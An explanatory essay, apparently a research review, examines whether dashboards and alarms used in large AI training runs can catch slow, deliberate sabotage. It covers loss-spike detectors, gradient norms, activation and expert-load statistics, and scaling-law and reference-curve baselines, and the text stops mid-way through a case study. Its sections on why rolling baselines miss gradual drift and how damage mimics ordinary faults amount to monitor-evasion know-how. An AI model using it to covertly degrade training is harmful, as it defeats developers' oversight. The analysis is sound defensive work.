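# Can monitoring of an AI training run detect slow, deliberate sabotage?

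## What do training teams watch, and what would slow sabotage look like?

During a training run, a program spends weeks or months adjusting an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large body of data. The biggest runs occupy thousands of processors. Teams monitor a run on dashboards that plot a handful of curves and raise an alarm when one doesn't fall, rise or hold steady as it should. Engineers built these dashboards to catch accidents. An attacker might instead harm a run slowly and on purpose, so that the damage looks like poor settings, bad data or a software bug. Nobody has published an experiment on a frontier run that directly tests whether the curves would reveal such an attack, or how long the team would take to suspect a person. The available evidence is indirect and comes from reports by teams that have trained large models,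 records of accidental faults, statistics, and a few real cases of sabotage.

### How a training run works

A language model learns by prediction. The program feeds it text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

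loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

The sum runs over N tokens, and the unit is the nat. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave the right token a probability of 100% every time. A loss of 0.88 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the right tokens is about 41% (e to the power −0.88). Lower is better, and a healthy curve drops steeply at the start, then falls slowly for almost all of the remaining run.

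Few teams publish a detailed account of a training run. One such account, *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. In each step of the largest model's training, the program takes a batch of about 34 million tokens and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. Software called the optimizer uses the gradient to move every parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. The main stage of that model's training took 450,000 steps and used 15.1 trillion tokens.

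In its simplest form, the optimizer's rule is: new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient. The K2 Team used AdamW, a common refinement that replaces the raw gradient with a running average over recent steps, divides that average by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, and also shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. The learning rate still controls how far the parameters move. A rate that is too high makes them overshoot, so the loss jumps around or rises, while one that is too low slows training and produces a worse model than the same amount of computation could have produced. Teams usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start (over 4,500 steps in this case) and lower it later.

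No single processor can hold a model this large, so the K2 Team divided the model's weight matrices among the eight processors inside each server, and divided each batch among the servers. The processors then combine their gradients so that the whole cluster applies one common update. A wrong number computed on one processor therefore goes into the combined gradient, and from there into the model.

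About every 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, the program also saves the state of the run as a checkpoint. When a machine fails, the job automatically restarts from the latest checkpoint. Sometimes the training itself goes wrong, most often with a loss spike, a sudden and usually brief jump in the loss above its recent level. The team may then do a rollback, which means returning to a checkpoint from before the problem began. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks.

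All this describes pre-training, which uses most of the computation. Mid-training continues the same prediction task on more carefully chosen data (about 1.9 trillion tokens for this model), while the passages grow from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a programming sandbox, a checking program scores the outcome, and the optimizer makes successful behaviour more likely. Teams mainly watch this score during reinforcement learning, rather than the prediction loss.

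These planned changes make monitoring harder because they can raise the loss when nothing is wrong. Halfway through pre-training, the K2 Team switched to a new mixture of data and reset the optimizer. The loss had averaged 0.88 before the switch. It averaged 1.10 over the next hundred steps and was still 0.98 at the end of pre-training. The levels before and after the switch can't be compared because the new text was different.

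### The four signals

The loss is the easiest signal to collect because every training step produces one, though people don't look at every step. In the *K2-Horizon* runs, a monitoring program started every 30 minutes, checked the last 35 minutes of losses, and rolled the run back to a checkpoint if they had stayed far too high.

Teams also get the gradient norm at every step, which measures the overall size of the parameter change that one batch calls for. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries. A high value means that the batch calls for an unusually large change, either because the batch is odd or because the model is in a fragile state. Most teams also cap the norm, which is known as clipping. The K2 Team scaled any gradient with a norm above 1.0 down to a norm of 1.0 before the optimizer used it, and logged the norm from before clipping.

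Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. There are far too many to store, so teams record summary statistics such as the average size or the largest value. *Loss curve forensics*, an undated practitioner's checklist, recommends taking these statistics from a sample of layers. They matter because a few very large activations can destabilise a run. A standard network component rescales each layer's numbers to a typical size of about 1, but in a layer 8,192 numbers wide, a single number can still reach about 90. The K2 Team changed this component in four of its models to lower that maximum.

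Periodic evaluations are the slowest signal and the closest to measuring what people want from a model. The team tests a checkpoint on exam questions, school mathematics or programming problems, or simply measures its loss on text held back from training. The K2 Team kept a checkpoint for this purpose roughly every 5,000 steps, or about 90 over a pre-training run of 450,000 steps. Teams can also use evaluations to investigate a specific concern. After several loss spikes in the training of *BioMatrix* (2026), a model for biology, its developers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data, looking for harm that the training loss might not show. They found no meaningful difference.

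Some teams run quick tests of a model's abilities on the same schedule as their other measurements. The dashboard in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that trained existing DeepSeek models further, logged the loss, the gradient norm and the count of invalid numbers every 500 steps, along with measures of general ability such as a score on 200 fixed Python problems. The dashboard was for developers to read and did not control the run. Teams also monitor the hardware. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face engineers describe tracking temperatures, memory use and above all throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, while training the SmolLM3 model on 384 processors for nearly a month. These readings track the hardware's health and the run's speed, and both can be good while the model is learning badly.

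### What slow degradation is, and what it is not

Slow degradation is deliberate damage to a training run, spread over so many steps that no single step looks abnormal. The run finishes and produces a working model, but the model is worse than it should be for the compute used. We can express the harm as lost compute, the share of the run's computation that the damage wastes, and infer it from how much higher the loss is. If a damaged run of 450,000 steps ends at a loss that a healthy run would have reached after 405,000, the attacker has wasted a tenth of the computation.

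Slow sabotage requires access to the training data, the code and settings, or the machines. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists control over training data, model parameters and source code as separate attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Tampering with data leaves altered files, tampering with code leaves a changed line or setting, and tampering with a machine leaves results that differ from what neighbouring machines would compute.

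Unlike slow degradation, a crash stops the job, and the team knows within minutes. Slow degradation also differs from theft, which tends to dominate discussion of security at AI companies, because copying a model's parameters doesn't make the original any worse. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) place theft under confidentiality (keeping secrets) and tampering under integrity (the assurance that a system is free of unauthorised changes).

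Slow degradation also differs from a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only under some condition, such as a trigger phrase in the input. A backdoor's maker wants the model to be good at everything else, because a weak model would not get deployed, so the loss and the test scores should change little. In slow degradation, the decline in general ability is all of the damage, and there is no hidden behaviour to find. Banerjee and Aarne make the same distinction between "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. (Terms vary. NIST treats general degradation as an attack on availability, a word that Banerjee and Aarne keep for service outages.) Their analysis concentrates on poisoned data and leaves out bugs planted in the training infrastructure, though they call such attacks "quite plausible".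 Slow degradation as defined here includes both.

### What it would be mistaken for

Sabotage of this kind can easily pass for ordinary underperformance, because honest runs often fall short of their potential. When the loss flattens, an engineer would first suspect the learning rate. That was the harmless cause in an earlier run by the K2 Team, *K2-V2* (2025). The team had planned to lower the learning rate gradually to zero, but noticed during the run that the loss had flattened once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, and changed the plan to hold it at that level.

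Ordinary choices of this sort, which reasonable people would make differently, can also change the loss by amounts that might satisfy a saboteur. In a small pilot for *K2-V2*, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero raised the final loss by about 1%, from 2.815 to 2.845. For *K2-Horizon*, the team halved the batch size on three small models. The final training loss fell by between 2.7% and 5.1%, but the loss on held-out text improved by at most 1.1%, and in one case it got slightly worse. The apparent size of the effect therefore depends on which text is used to measure it.

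Training data offers just as much room for sabotage. A low-quality source makes a model worse, and good text in a bad order can too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, advises drawing every batch from a fixed mixture of sources, because a model trained on one source after another forgets the earlier ones. Engineers at Hugging Face had a milder ordering problem. Their loss curve turned noisy, and they found that their loading software was reading passages from each document in sequence, so one long, poor file of computer code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the passages and the noise went away.

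Silent faults are bugs or hardware errors that make training wrong without causing a crash or an error message. Some are numerical. Training programs do much of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and a very small update to a parameter can be lost to rounding. The K2 Team warns in *K2-V2* that small learning rates may interact badly with numerical precision. Other silent faults come from a failing chip that returns a wrong result and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. With hundreds or thousands of processors in use, a faulty one is always a plausible explanation. When throughput collapsed on the SmolLM3 run, Hugging Face's engineers suspected hardware first. Overfull storage caused part of the problem. The engineers ruled out hardware as the cause of the remaining drops because the drops also appeared on any single server they tested. The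 drops stopped when they switched to the data-loading software from an earlier project.

### Detection, diagnosis, attribution

Monitoring for sabotage raises three separate questions: whether something is wrong, what is wrong, and whether someone did it deliberately. Later in the same Hugging Face run, the team detected a problem when SmolLM3 scored worse on tests than an older, smaller model had at the same point in training, but they could not tell the cause from the scores. To diagnose it, the engineers trained a small model twice, with and without splitting its weight matrices between processors. They traced the gap to a line of code that gave each of those processors the same random seed, so that parts of the model started out with correlated values. It was an ordinary mistake, and they corrected it and restarted the training.

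If someone had planted that line on purpose, the test scores, the comparison and the repair would all have been the same. Attribution means concluding that a person or organisation caused the damage on purpose, and identifying who it was. It requires evidence of who changed the line, from which account, and what else that account touched. None of the four signals contains this evidence. Detection delay, the time from the start of the damage to the first justified alarm, may be short even when the cause stays unclear for weeks. A team can also find and repair a fault without asking whether it was an accident.

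Experts disagree about how easily monitoring can detect sabotage. Some security analysts expect performance monitoring to catch it fairly easily. Banerjee and Aarne call it "relatively straightforward to detect", and NIST, writing mostly about classifiers, considers general degradation usually detectable because it causes a large drop in the metrics. Engineers who study silent faults report that these often don't show up in the usual curves. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes current monitoring as coarse, noisy and of little help with many training errors.

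## What do spike detectors, gradient norms and activation statistics catch?

Few teams describe their alarms in enough detail for an outsider to work out what would trigger them. *K2-Horizon* does so for the program that monitored the loss of its largest model. Going by the published settings, that program would catch a violent spike within about half an hour but would almost certainly miss a slow decline.

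### A production loss monitor

Every half hour, the program applies two tests to the recent losses. Under the restart test, if the losses at ten consecutive steps are all above 0.97 and the highest is above 1.2, the program relaunches the run from the last checkpoint before the spike began. Checkpoints are 250 steps apart, so a spike at step 199,555 sends the run back to step 199,500. The alert test needs only five consecutive steps above 0.95, with the highest above 0.99, and it notifies the engineers without changing the run.

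The team had used the same design for *K2-V2* and explained there why each test has two thresholds. Every loss in the window must exceed the lower threshold, which rules out isolated noisy steps. At least one loss must exceed the higher threshold, which rules out a loss that is high but stable. The second condition prevents false alarms, but it could also miss slow degradation that leaves the loss steady at a slightly higher level.

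All four thresholds are fixed loss values, so the team has to reset them whenever the normal range changes. The published values fit the end of the first phase of pre-training, before the switch to a new data mixture raised the average loss from 0.88 to 0.98 or more. With those values, healthy steps in the second phase would have set off the alert test almost continuously. Resetting the thresholds wouldn't help against slow degradation, because the loss of a slowly damaged run would normally keep falling, but by less than it should, and so move further below any fixed threshold.

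### Why a rolling baseline misses a drift

To count spikes after the fact, the K2 Team used a score that adapts to the current level of the loss:

spike score = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The rolling median is the median loss over the most recent 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those losses from the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. Medians are used because a few extreme losses barely change them. The score is therefore how many of these standard deviations a step's loss lies above the rolling median, and the team counts any score above 5 as a spike.

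In one harmless case, the loss jumped to 1.07 for a single step, 0.18 nats above the rolling median of 0.89. Its score of about 15 made it a clear spike and implies that the usual fluctuation at that point was about 0.012 nats (0.18 ÷ 15). The restart test would not have triggered, because it needs ten high steps in a row, and training continued unaffected.

Now suppose that damage adds 0.1 nats to the loss at a steady rate over a run of 450,000 steps. The window covers 4,500 steps, and the median of a steadily changing quantity is roughly its value in the middle of the window, 2,250 steps ago. The damage adds only 0.0005 nats in 2,250 steps, so it raises the baseline almost as fast as the loss and never widens the gap between them by more than about a twenty-fourth of a usual fluctuation. The same 0.1 nats arriving in one step would score about 8. A healthy loss is also falling, so the current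 loss tends to sit slightly below the median, and the damage only makes a slightly negative score a little less negative.

A longer window would lag further behind and pick up more of the drift. But a healthy loss changes a good deal over tens of thousands of steps as well, and the score would then mostly measure normal progress. Drift needs a separate test, one that either adds up deviations too small to flag individually or compares the loss with a reference curve, the level a healthy run should have reached by that point. (Four of the *K2-Horizon* models had nearly matching loss curves after rescaling, which is one possible basis for such a curve.)

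### How often ordinary runs spike

Sudden damage would show up in the spike score, but among many other spikes. On the 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 Team counted 83 spike episodes in the first phase of pre-training and 71 in the second. (An episode begins when the score passes 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.) These counts cover only the path that led to the final model. Each time the run returned to a checkpoint, the steps already taken after that checkpoint became an erased branch, and the erased branches hold another 184 episodes from the first phase and 38 from the second. An investigator would want the logs of those branches too, because the final loss curve leaves out 59% of all the episodes.

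Most episodes were short. Half of those on the kept path in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, although their median peak score was about 17 and the highest was about 950. The usual response was to resume from the latest checkpoint. The 40 rollbacks are the cases where the run went back further, by up to 4,217 steps, and 35 of them followed a spike.

An ordinary run can look strange. Late in the first phase, near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and failed again at almost the same place. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Only a return to step 196,000 got the run past this point. New spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.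 The team deliberately set no limit on how often the program can return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to that checkpoint.

Failures that return later in a run after engineers work around them have a more ordinary explanation than tampering, though someone new to training might suspect tampering after forty failures in one spot. In experiments on small models, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, but this only postponed the next spikes. They concluded that the cause lies partly in the state of the parameters or the optimizer, not just in the data.

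Planned changes to training also cause spikes. In *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, the most visible spikes came when the batch size increased. The learning rate rose with the batch size, but the optimizer's running estimate of the gradient's size still reflected the smaller batches, so the updates were too large for a few steps. Those spikes faded without intervention. The *K2-V2* team also let narrow spikes pass and rolled back only after wide ones, which it sometimes found to hurt the model's performance on tasks.

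A team would have trouble telling whether its run spikes more often than normal, because the normal rate varies widely. The largest *K2-Horizon* model needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase and 4.6 in its second, while four of the smaller models needed at most 1.2. Differences in data don't explain all of the variation. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller model's kept path contains 403 spike episodes and the larger model's contains 100.

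The timing of spikes is no more reliable as a clue. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the *K2-Horizon* runs with a constant learning rate, only 43% to 67% came that early, compared with 91% in the one run whose rate gradually fell. The team suspects that later spikes continue because the learning rate stays high for so long. An engineer who had learned from *K2-V2* to distrust late spikes would have suspected most of the newer runs without good reason.

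### The gradient norm

In the K2 Team's test on the 375-billion-parameter model, the gradient norm helped predict a spike only over the ten steps before it. The team was testing whether the norm might give earlier warning than the loss, since the gradient determines the next change to the parameters. It estimated the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the norm over the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. For each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

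Ten steps of warning is too little to be of much use, and the team notes that the rise may already be part of the spike. Episodes are also rare. On the kept path of the first phase, one began about once every 2,500 steps. Nearly doubling the odds makes that about once every 1,300 steps, so an alarm on this signal would almost always be false.

Forecasts from the early part of a run don't solve the problem either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and 8 other forecasting methods on 682 real training runs. Each method received the first fifth of a run, and the language models also received its settings, a description and parts of its code. The best methods predicted smooth loss curves well, but no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

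A gradient norm recorded after clipping can't exceed the clipping limit, which is usually 1.0. The largest norm in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a set of 32 small training runs, was about 385, and after clipping it would look the same as a norm of 1.1. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason for recording the norm before clipping. Clipping also limits how much harm one odd batch can do, so a very high norm before clipping doesn't mean the model has changed much.

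The number of harmless alarms depends on the rule and the run. In *K2-Horizon*, clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a smaller run, it took effect on 0.16% of steps after the start-up period, never on two steps in a row. That run also had a stricter rule, which skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm passed 5, and only two batches triggered it. *Does the Mixer Matter?* flagged any norm more than five times the median of the previous 100. This flagged 4,089 of 11.6 million updates, or roughly 130 per run, and all 32 runs finished. Its small batches may have made the norm unusually noisy. Like the spike score, this rule is weak against slow drift because its baseline moves with the drift, and a baseline of 100 steps does so even more closely.

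Engineers do look at longer trends in the gradient norm. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling* treats isolated spikes as the likely result of difficult batches, and persistent growth as evidence of instability. Yet in the run described in *K2-V2*, the norm rose slowly for the first half of training and then declined, and the resulting model was good. Its developers were puzzled by the decline, because other researchers had seen norms rise toward the end of training. A gradual change in the norm is weak evidence that something is wrong, because experts don't know which trend to expect in a healthy run.

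A more basic limitation is that the gradient norm doesn't measure the gradient's direction. Bad data or a software fault can make that direction slightly wrong without changing the norm.

### Activation and weight statistics

Measurements from inside the network can reveal some faults before they show up in the loss. Each measurement responds to a particular kind of fault, so a team has to know roughly what it is looking for.

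Attention logits are a common statistic to monitor. They are the raw scores an attention layer gives earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one. If they grow very large, the layer puts nearly all its weight on a single token and training can become unstable. Fast attention software never stores the full set of scores, so reading the largest one is awkward. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with 314 billion parameters, reports modifying the software to output the maximum for each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) with negligible overhead. The team checked these maximums every ten steps and scaled down the weights of any head whose maximum exceeded 100. They raised the limit to 200 for training on very long passages, so even within one project there was no single normal value.

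A statistic that takes less compute uses the keys, the vectors against which the model compares the current token. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) divides the largest squared key length in a passage by the average and suggests a warning when the result exceeds 5. Among 5,888 heads in 16 finished models, 99.8% were at or below that value. The other dozen or so would have triggered the warning in working models. The threshold comes from finished models, and nobody has yet validated it on a live run.

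The output logits, from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, can reveal a problem that builds up for most of a run. Chen and colleagues trained two models with 404 million parameters at different learning rates. The loss curves were nearly identical until late in training, when the loss of the model with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. Its output logits had been growing at an accelerating pace. In a related comparison of smaller models, however, the logits also grew in a run that used more precise arithmetic and stayed stable, so an alarm based on growth alone would have been false. Chen and colleagues could distinguish the failing runs by recalculating the logits in 32-bit arithmetic and comparing them with the originals. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The researchers provoked these failures with high learning rates,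 and used small batches and no weight decay (the slight shrinking of every parameter at each step) to make them appear sooner. Even so, the failures show that a fault can build up while the loss curve looks healthy.

Average activation size and the largest activation can also diverge. *Motif 3* reports that after a penalty on extreme outputs was added, the isolated outliers disappeared, but the overall size of the outputs kept increasing, spread over many more channels. A monitor that tracked only the maximum would have wrongly indicated that the problem was over.

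### Expert load

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Motif 3* has 384 such experts in each of 51 layers and uses eight per token, plus one that all tokens share. The arrangement can go wrong by itself, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, improves, and then attracts still more tokens. The *Motif 3* team published unusually specific guidelines for judging the experts' health:

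| Statistic | Usually healthy | Warning level | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent to the least-used expert, divided by the median | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 | An expert gets too little training |
| Smallest size of an expert's output weights, divided by the median | Above 0.8 | Below 0.5 | An expert receives tokens but contributes less and less |
| Highest similarity between two experts' average outputs | Below 0.5 | Above 0.8 | Experts duplicate each other |
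| Largest activation, divided by the typical size | – | Above about 10 | Outliers that may lead to instability |

These rules of thumb come from one project, where they proved useful. When routing collapsed in some early layers, the team noticed and copied in the router settings of a healthy neighbouring layer. The problem did not return after these repairs.

Averaging a measurement over the whole model can hide a fault that shows in only a few layers. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes training a model with 30 billion parameters. In one pilot run, the measure of load imbalance for the whole model stayed in its normal range while two of the 48 layers went badly wrong. By 3 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in layer 15 was receiving more than 15 times an equal share. AI agents searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and traced the problem to a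 bad interaction between the optimizer and a change to the load-balancing code.

It is less certain that the imbalance did harm or gave early warning of it. In the main run, the imbalance in layer 15 rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens. Benchmark gains shrank over the same period and had mostly stopped by its end. The team calls this a possible association. But when it briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens, their average score still rose from 65.3 to 66.8, so the model may have been learning more than its flat benchmark scores suggested.

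### Changes in the weights

Simple statistics about a model's weights can show that training has stalled. In *K2-V2*, the parameter norm (the overall size of all the weights) drifted down, then almost stopped changing at the same very low learning rates where the loss flattened.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a slow, hidden fault in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters several times, once normally and the other times with a deliberate rounding fault in the attention calculation, and then examined how the attention weights had changed over the last 500 steps. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of samples, while a consistent error grows in direct proportion. The consistent error therefore eventually outgrows the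 random errors, and the changes in the weights concentrate in a few directions.

With the most severe version of the fault, this concentration was obvious by step 15,000. A measure of how many directions shared the change had fallen to 51% of its value in the normal run. The same measure applied to the weights themselves was still at 96%, because earlier values diluted the recent damage. The loss and gradient norm were still falling, and scores on a benchmark were still improving. The loss turned upward only near step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later. With a milder version, the loss did not turn upward until about step 36,000.

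That result is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers knew which fault they had introduced and designed the measurement to find it. They also had an undamaged run to compare with, which they needed because changes in a healthy model can be concentrated too, and the warning sign was the difference from the normal run. A different healthy model is a poor substitute. The researchers measured the average similarity between the router's weights for different experts in published models and found it was close to 0 in one family and about 0.5 in another, although all the models worked well. With the mildest fault, the changes to the attention weights at step 35,000 differed from the normal run by only 3.5% on their basic measure and 9.9% on a more sensitive one. Most teams can afford only one full-length run of a large model, so they would have no undamaged run to compare with to notice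 a difference of that size.

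## How can a team tell that a smoothly falling loss is too high?

The loss still falls in a slowly damaged run, so a team has to know where the curve should be to see that it is too high. A second, undamaged run would show this, but it would take too much computing time. *No Second Run* estimates that one full pre-training run takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours over several months. Even an experiment that isolates a single suspected cause takes processor-weeks, so teams never test most of their suspicions on a full run.

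Shorter pilot runs are a poor replacement. The project described in *No Second Run* stopped one pilot after 1 trillion tokens and another after 3 trillion, then started the main run. At the 1-trillion mark, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. But the team had changed the data and the settings between runs, so nobody can say how large the gain should have been. If damage had lowered the main run's score by two points, the run would still have looked like a clear improvement.

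Extrapolating from the run's own history doesn't solve the problem either, because that history includes any damage already done. It works only moderately well even for runs that fail openly, which a slowly degraded run never does. Zhao and colleagues let each of several monitors raise one alarm per run, with a threshold meant to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor, a statistical classifier using summary statistics of the curves, caught 41% of the failures, and a simple spike rule caught 17%. These results exclude a monitor that used the same measurement the researchers had used to label 38 of the 100 failures.

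The remaining option is to compare the loss with baselines built from smaller runs. A scaling law predicts the final loss, and a reference curve predicts how far above its final value the loss should be at each point in training.

### Forecasting the level

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many small runs and then use to predict the loss of a larger one. A common form is:

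loss = E + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The team fits the five constants to the small runs, then uses the large run's planned N and D to calculate its expected loss.

Such forecasts can be very accurate. The Marin team published a forecast for the largest run in its open Delphi model family before training it, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description page for one of the family's models. The run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 10^23 arithmetic operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. On a loss of 2.25, that is an error of less than 0.005,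 though even a small gap in loss can correspond to a lot of lost compute.

Publishing the forecast before the run also helps security, because nobody can later adjust the target to fit a disappointing result. In a second case from the same team, Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the forecast loss for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters was 2.252, and the run finished with a lower loss. This exposes a weakness of the baseline. If a healthy run can finish below its forecast, damage that raised the loss by exactly that margin would have left the run on target.

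The leading companies also treat the loss as predictable. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a description of predictable test loss as one of two defining characteristics of the GPT approach. But the accuracy of a forecast for a new model depends on how closely the small runs resemble it. The Delphi recipe covers compute-optimal training, which balances model size against data to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, but many production models use far more data per parameter.

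*No Second Run* is more sceptical. It points out that seemingly minor choices in fitting the formula change its exponents, and that small differences among the small runs grow large at trillions of tokens. Extrapolating from smaller runs also assumes that only size changes. When the architecture, settings, software and data mixture change together, the small-scale study needed to account for this can cost as much as the run it was meant to protect. The project therefore used its pilots to find faults, not to extrapolate scores. I would give this objection a lot of weight for a company's first run with a new design, but much less for a team that repeats a stable recipe, as Marin did.

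A forecast of the final loss can reveal damage only at the end of a run, after the compute has been used. If the learning rate is constant, a team can check the loss throughout the run, because each step is equivalent to the end of a shorter run and the same formula gives its expected loss. But many teams lower the rate late in training, which produces an extra drop in the loss. Before that drop, a healthy run's loss can be far above the forecast.

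Researchers have fitted formulas that describe the whole loss curve and account for the learning rate. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that such formulas fit the loss curves of models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with an average error below 2%. That error could be ten times as large as the error in Marin's endpoint forecast, and fitting a curve is usually easier than predicting the loss of a much larger run.

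### Predicting the shape

A reference curve needs no formula for the whole descent, because a smaller run supplies it. The method relies on a regularity that Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, discovered in small networks. Some of these were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 10 to 80 million parameters, which learned to predict chess moves or image data. The researchers rescaled each loss curve as follows:

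normalised loss at x = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

L(x) is the loss after a fraction x of the run, L(1) is the final loss, and L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. After this rescaling, the loss curves of different-sized models lay almost on top of one another, an effect called loss-curve collapse.

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They got the best match by setting L₀ to zero, which means dividing each curve by its final value. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 halfway through training and 2.5 at the end, while a larger one has 2.4 and 2.0. Both have a normalised loss of 1.2 at the halfway point.

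The scaling law helps explain why this works. Studies find that its two exponents are roughly equal, so we can write both as a. If a model trains on k tokens per parameter in total, then after a fraction x of the run it has used x × k × N tokens, and the part of the loss above E is:

N^−a × (A + B × (xk)^−a)

Dividing by the final value, where x = 1, cancels the factor N^−a:

(A + B × (xk)^−a) / (A + B × k^−a)

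The model's size no longer appears in the expression, so models of every size should follow the same curve. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues argue that other schedules change the curve's shape in the same way for models of every size.

The result still depends on k, so the match requires the same number of tokens per parameter. With more tokens per parameter, the normalised loss falls earlier and then stays flat for longer.

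The optimizer's timescale must match too. AdamW's weight decay makes the effect of old updates fade, so the parameters behave like a running average of recent updates. The timescale is the length of that average as a share of the run:

timescale = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

For the 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, the published settings give a timescale of 1 / (0.00015 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about a tenth of the run. Bergsma and colleagues separately varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size (a larger batch means fewer steps for the same data). The curve changed shape in the same way whenever the timescale changed by the same amount. A wrong value for any of these settings would therefore tend to change the curve's shape, but a team couldn't tell from the shape alone which setting was wrong.

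The remaining condition is that the learning rate has to rise and fall at the same fractions of the run in every model. Even the start-up period matters. In one group of models, it took up different shares of the run, and Bergsma and colleagues attributed small early deviations to that difference.

Ordinary model families often fail these conditions. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't line up, because both the tokens per parameter and the timescale varied with size. A team that wants a reference curve has to plan for one before training begins. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs only a tenth of the data, and so about a hundredth of the compute. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same collapse in models that generate images.

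### Why the match can be closer than two runs of the same model

Two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. A reference curve may still reveal deviations smaller than this noise. Qiu and colleagues found that when the learning rate falls to zero, the normalised curves of different-sized models can differ by less than the raw curves of repeated runs of one model. In some cases this held for the whole second half of training.

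The explanation is that a run's luck persists, so a run whose loss is slightly above average at 80% of training will probably still be slightly above average at the end. If ψ(x) is the percentage by which a run's loss exceeds its expected value at fraction x of training, dividing by the run's own final loss leaves an error of roughly ψ(x) − ψ(1). The luck accumulated before x appears in both terms and cancels, leaving only the noise from the remaining steps, which is small when the learning rate is small. With a constant learning rate, the normalised curves varied about as much as repeated runs did.

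This makes the shape a sensitive test for poor settings. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for networks of every width, when it should have changed with the width. Some of the smaller networks ended with almost the same losses as correctly configured ones, but their normalised curves were visibly different.

The noise cancels only if the team uses the run's actual final loss, which nobody knows until the run is over. If a team monitoring a live run substitutes an expected final loss, the noise is again as large as the ordinary variation between runs.

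The loss at individual steps is also much noisier than the trend. In one of the image models that Chickering and colleagues trained, the variation from batch to batch was 4 to 7 times as large as the improvement over 10,000 steps in the part of the loss that training can remove. A team therefore needs to average the loss over many steps to compare it with a reference curve.

### The Celerity fault

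The best evidence that a reference curve can expose a hidden fault comes from an accident. Bergsma and colleagues were training a family of models called Celerity. One had 1.8 billion parameters and was to be trained on 424 billion tokens, or about 234 per parameter. Its raw loss curve, after smoothing, showed a sudden rise only once the run was more than 90% complete.

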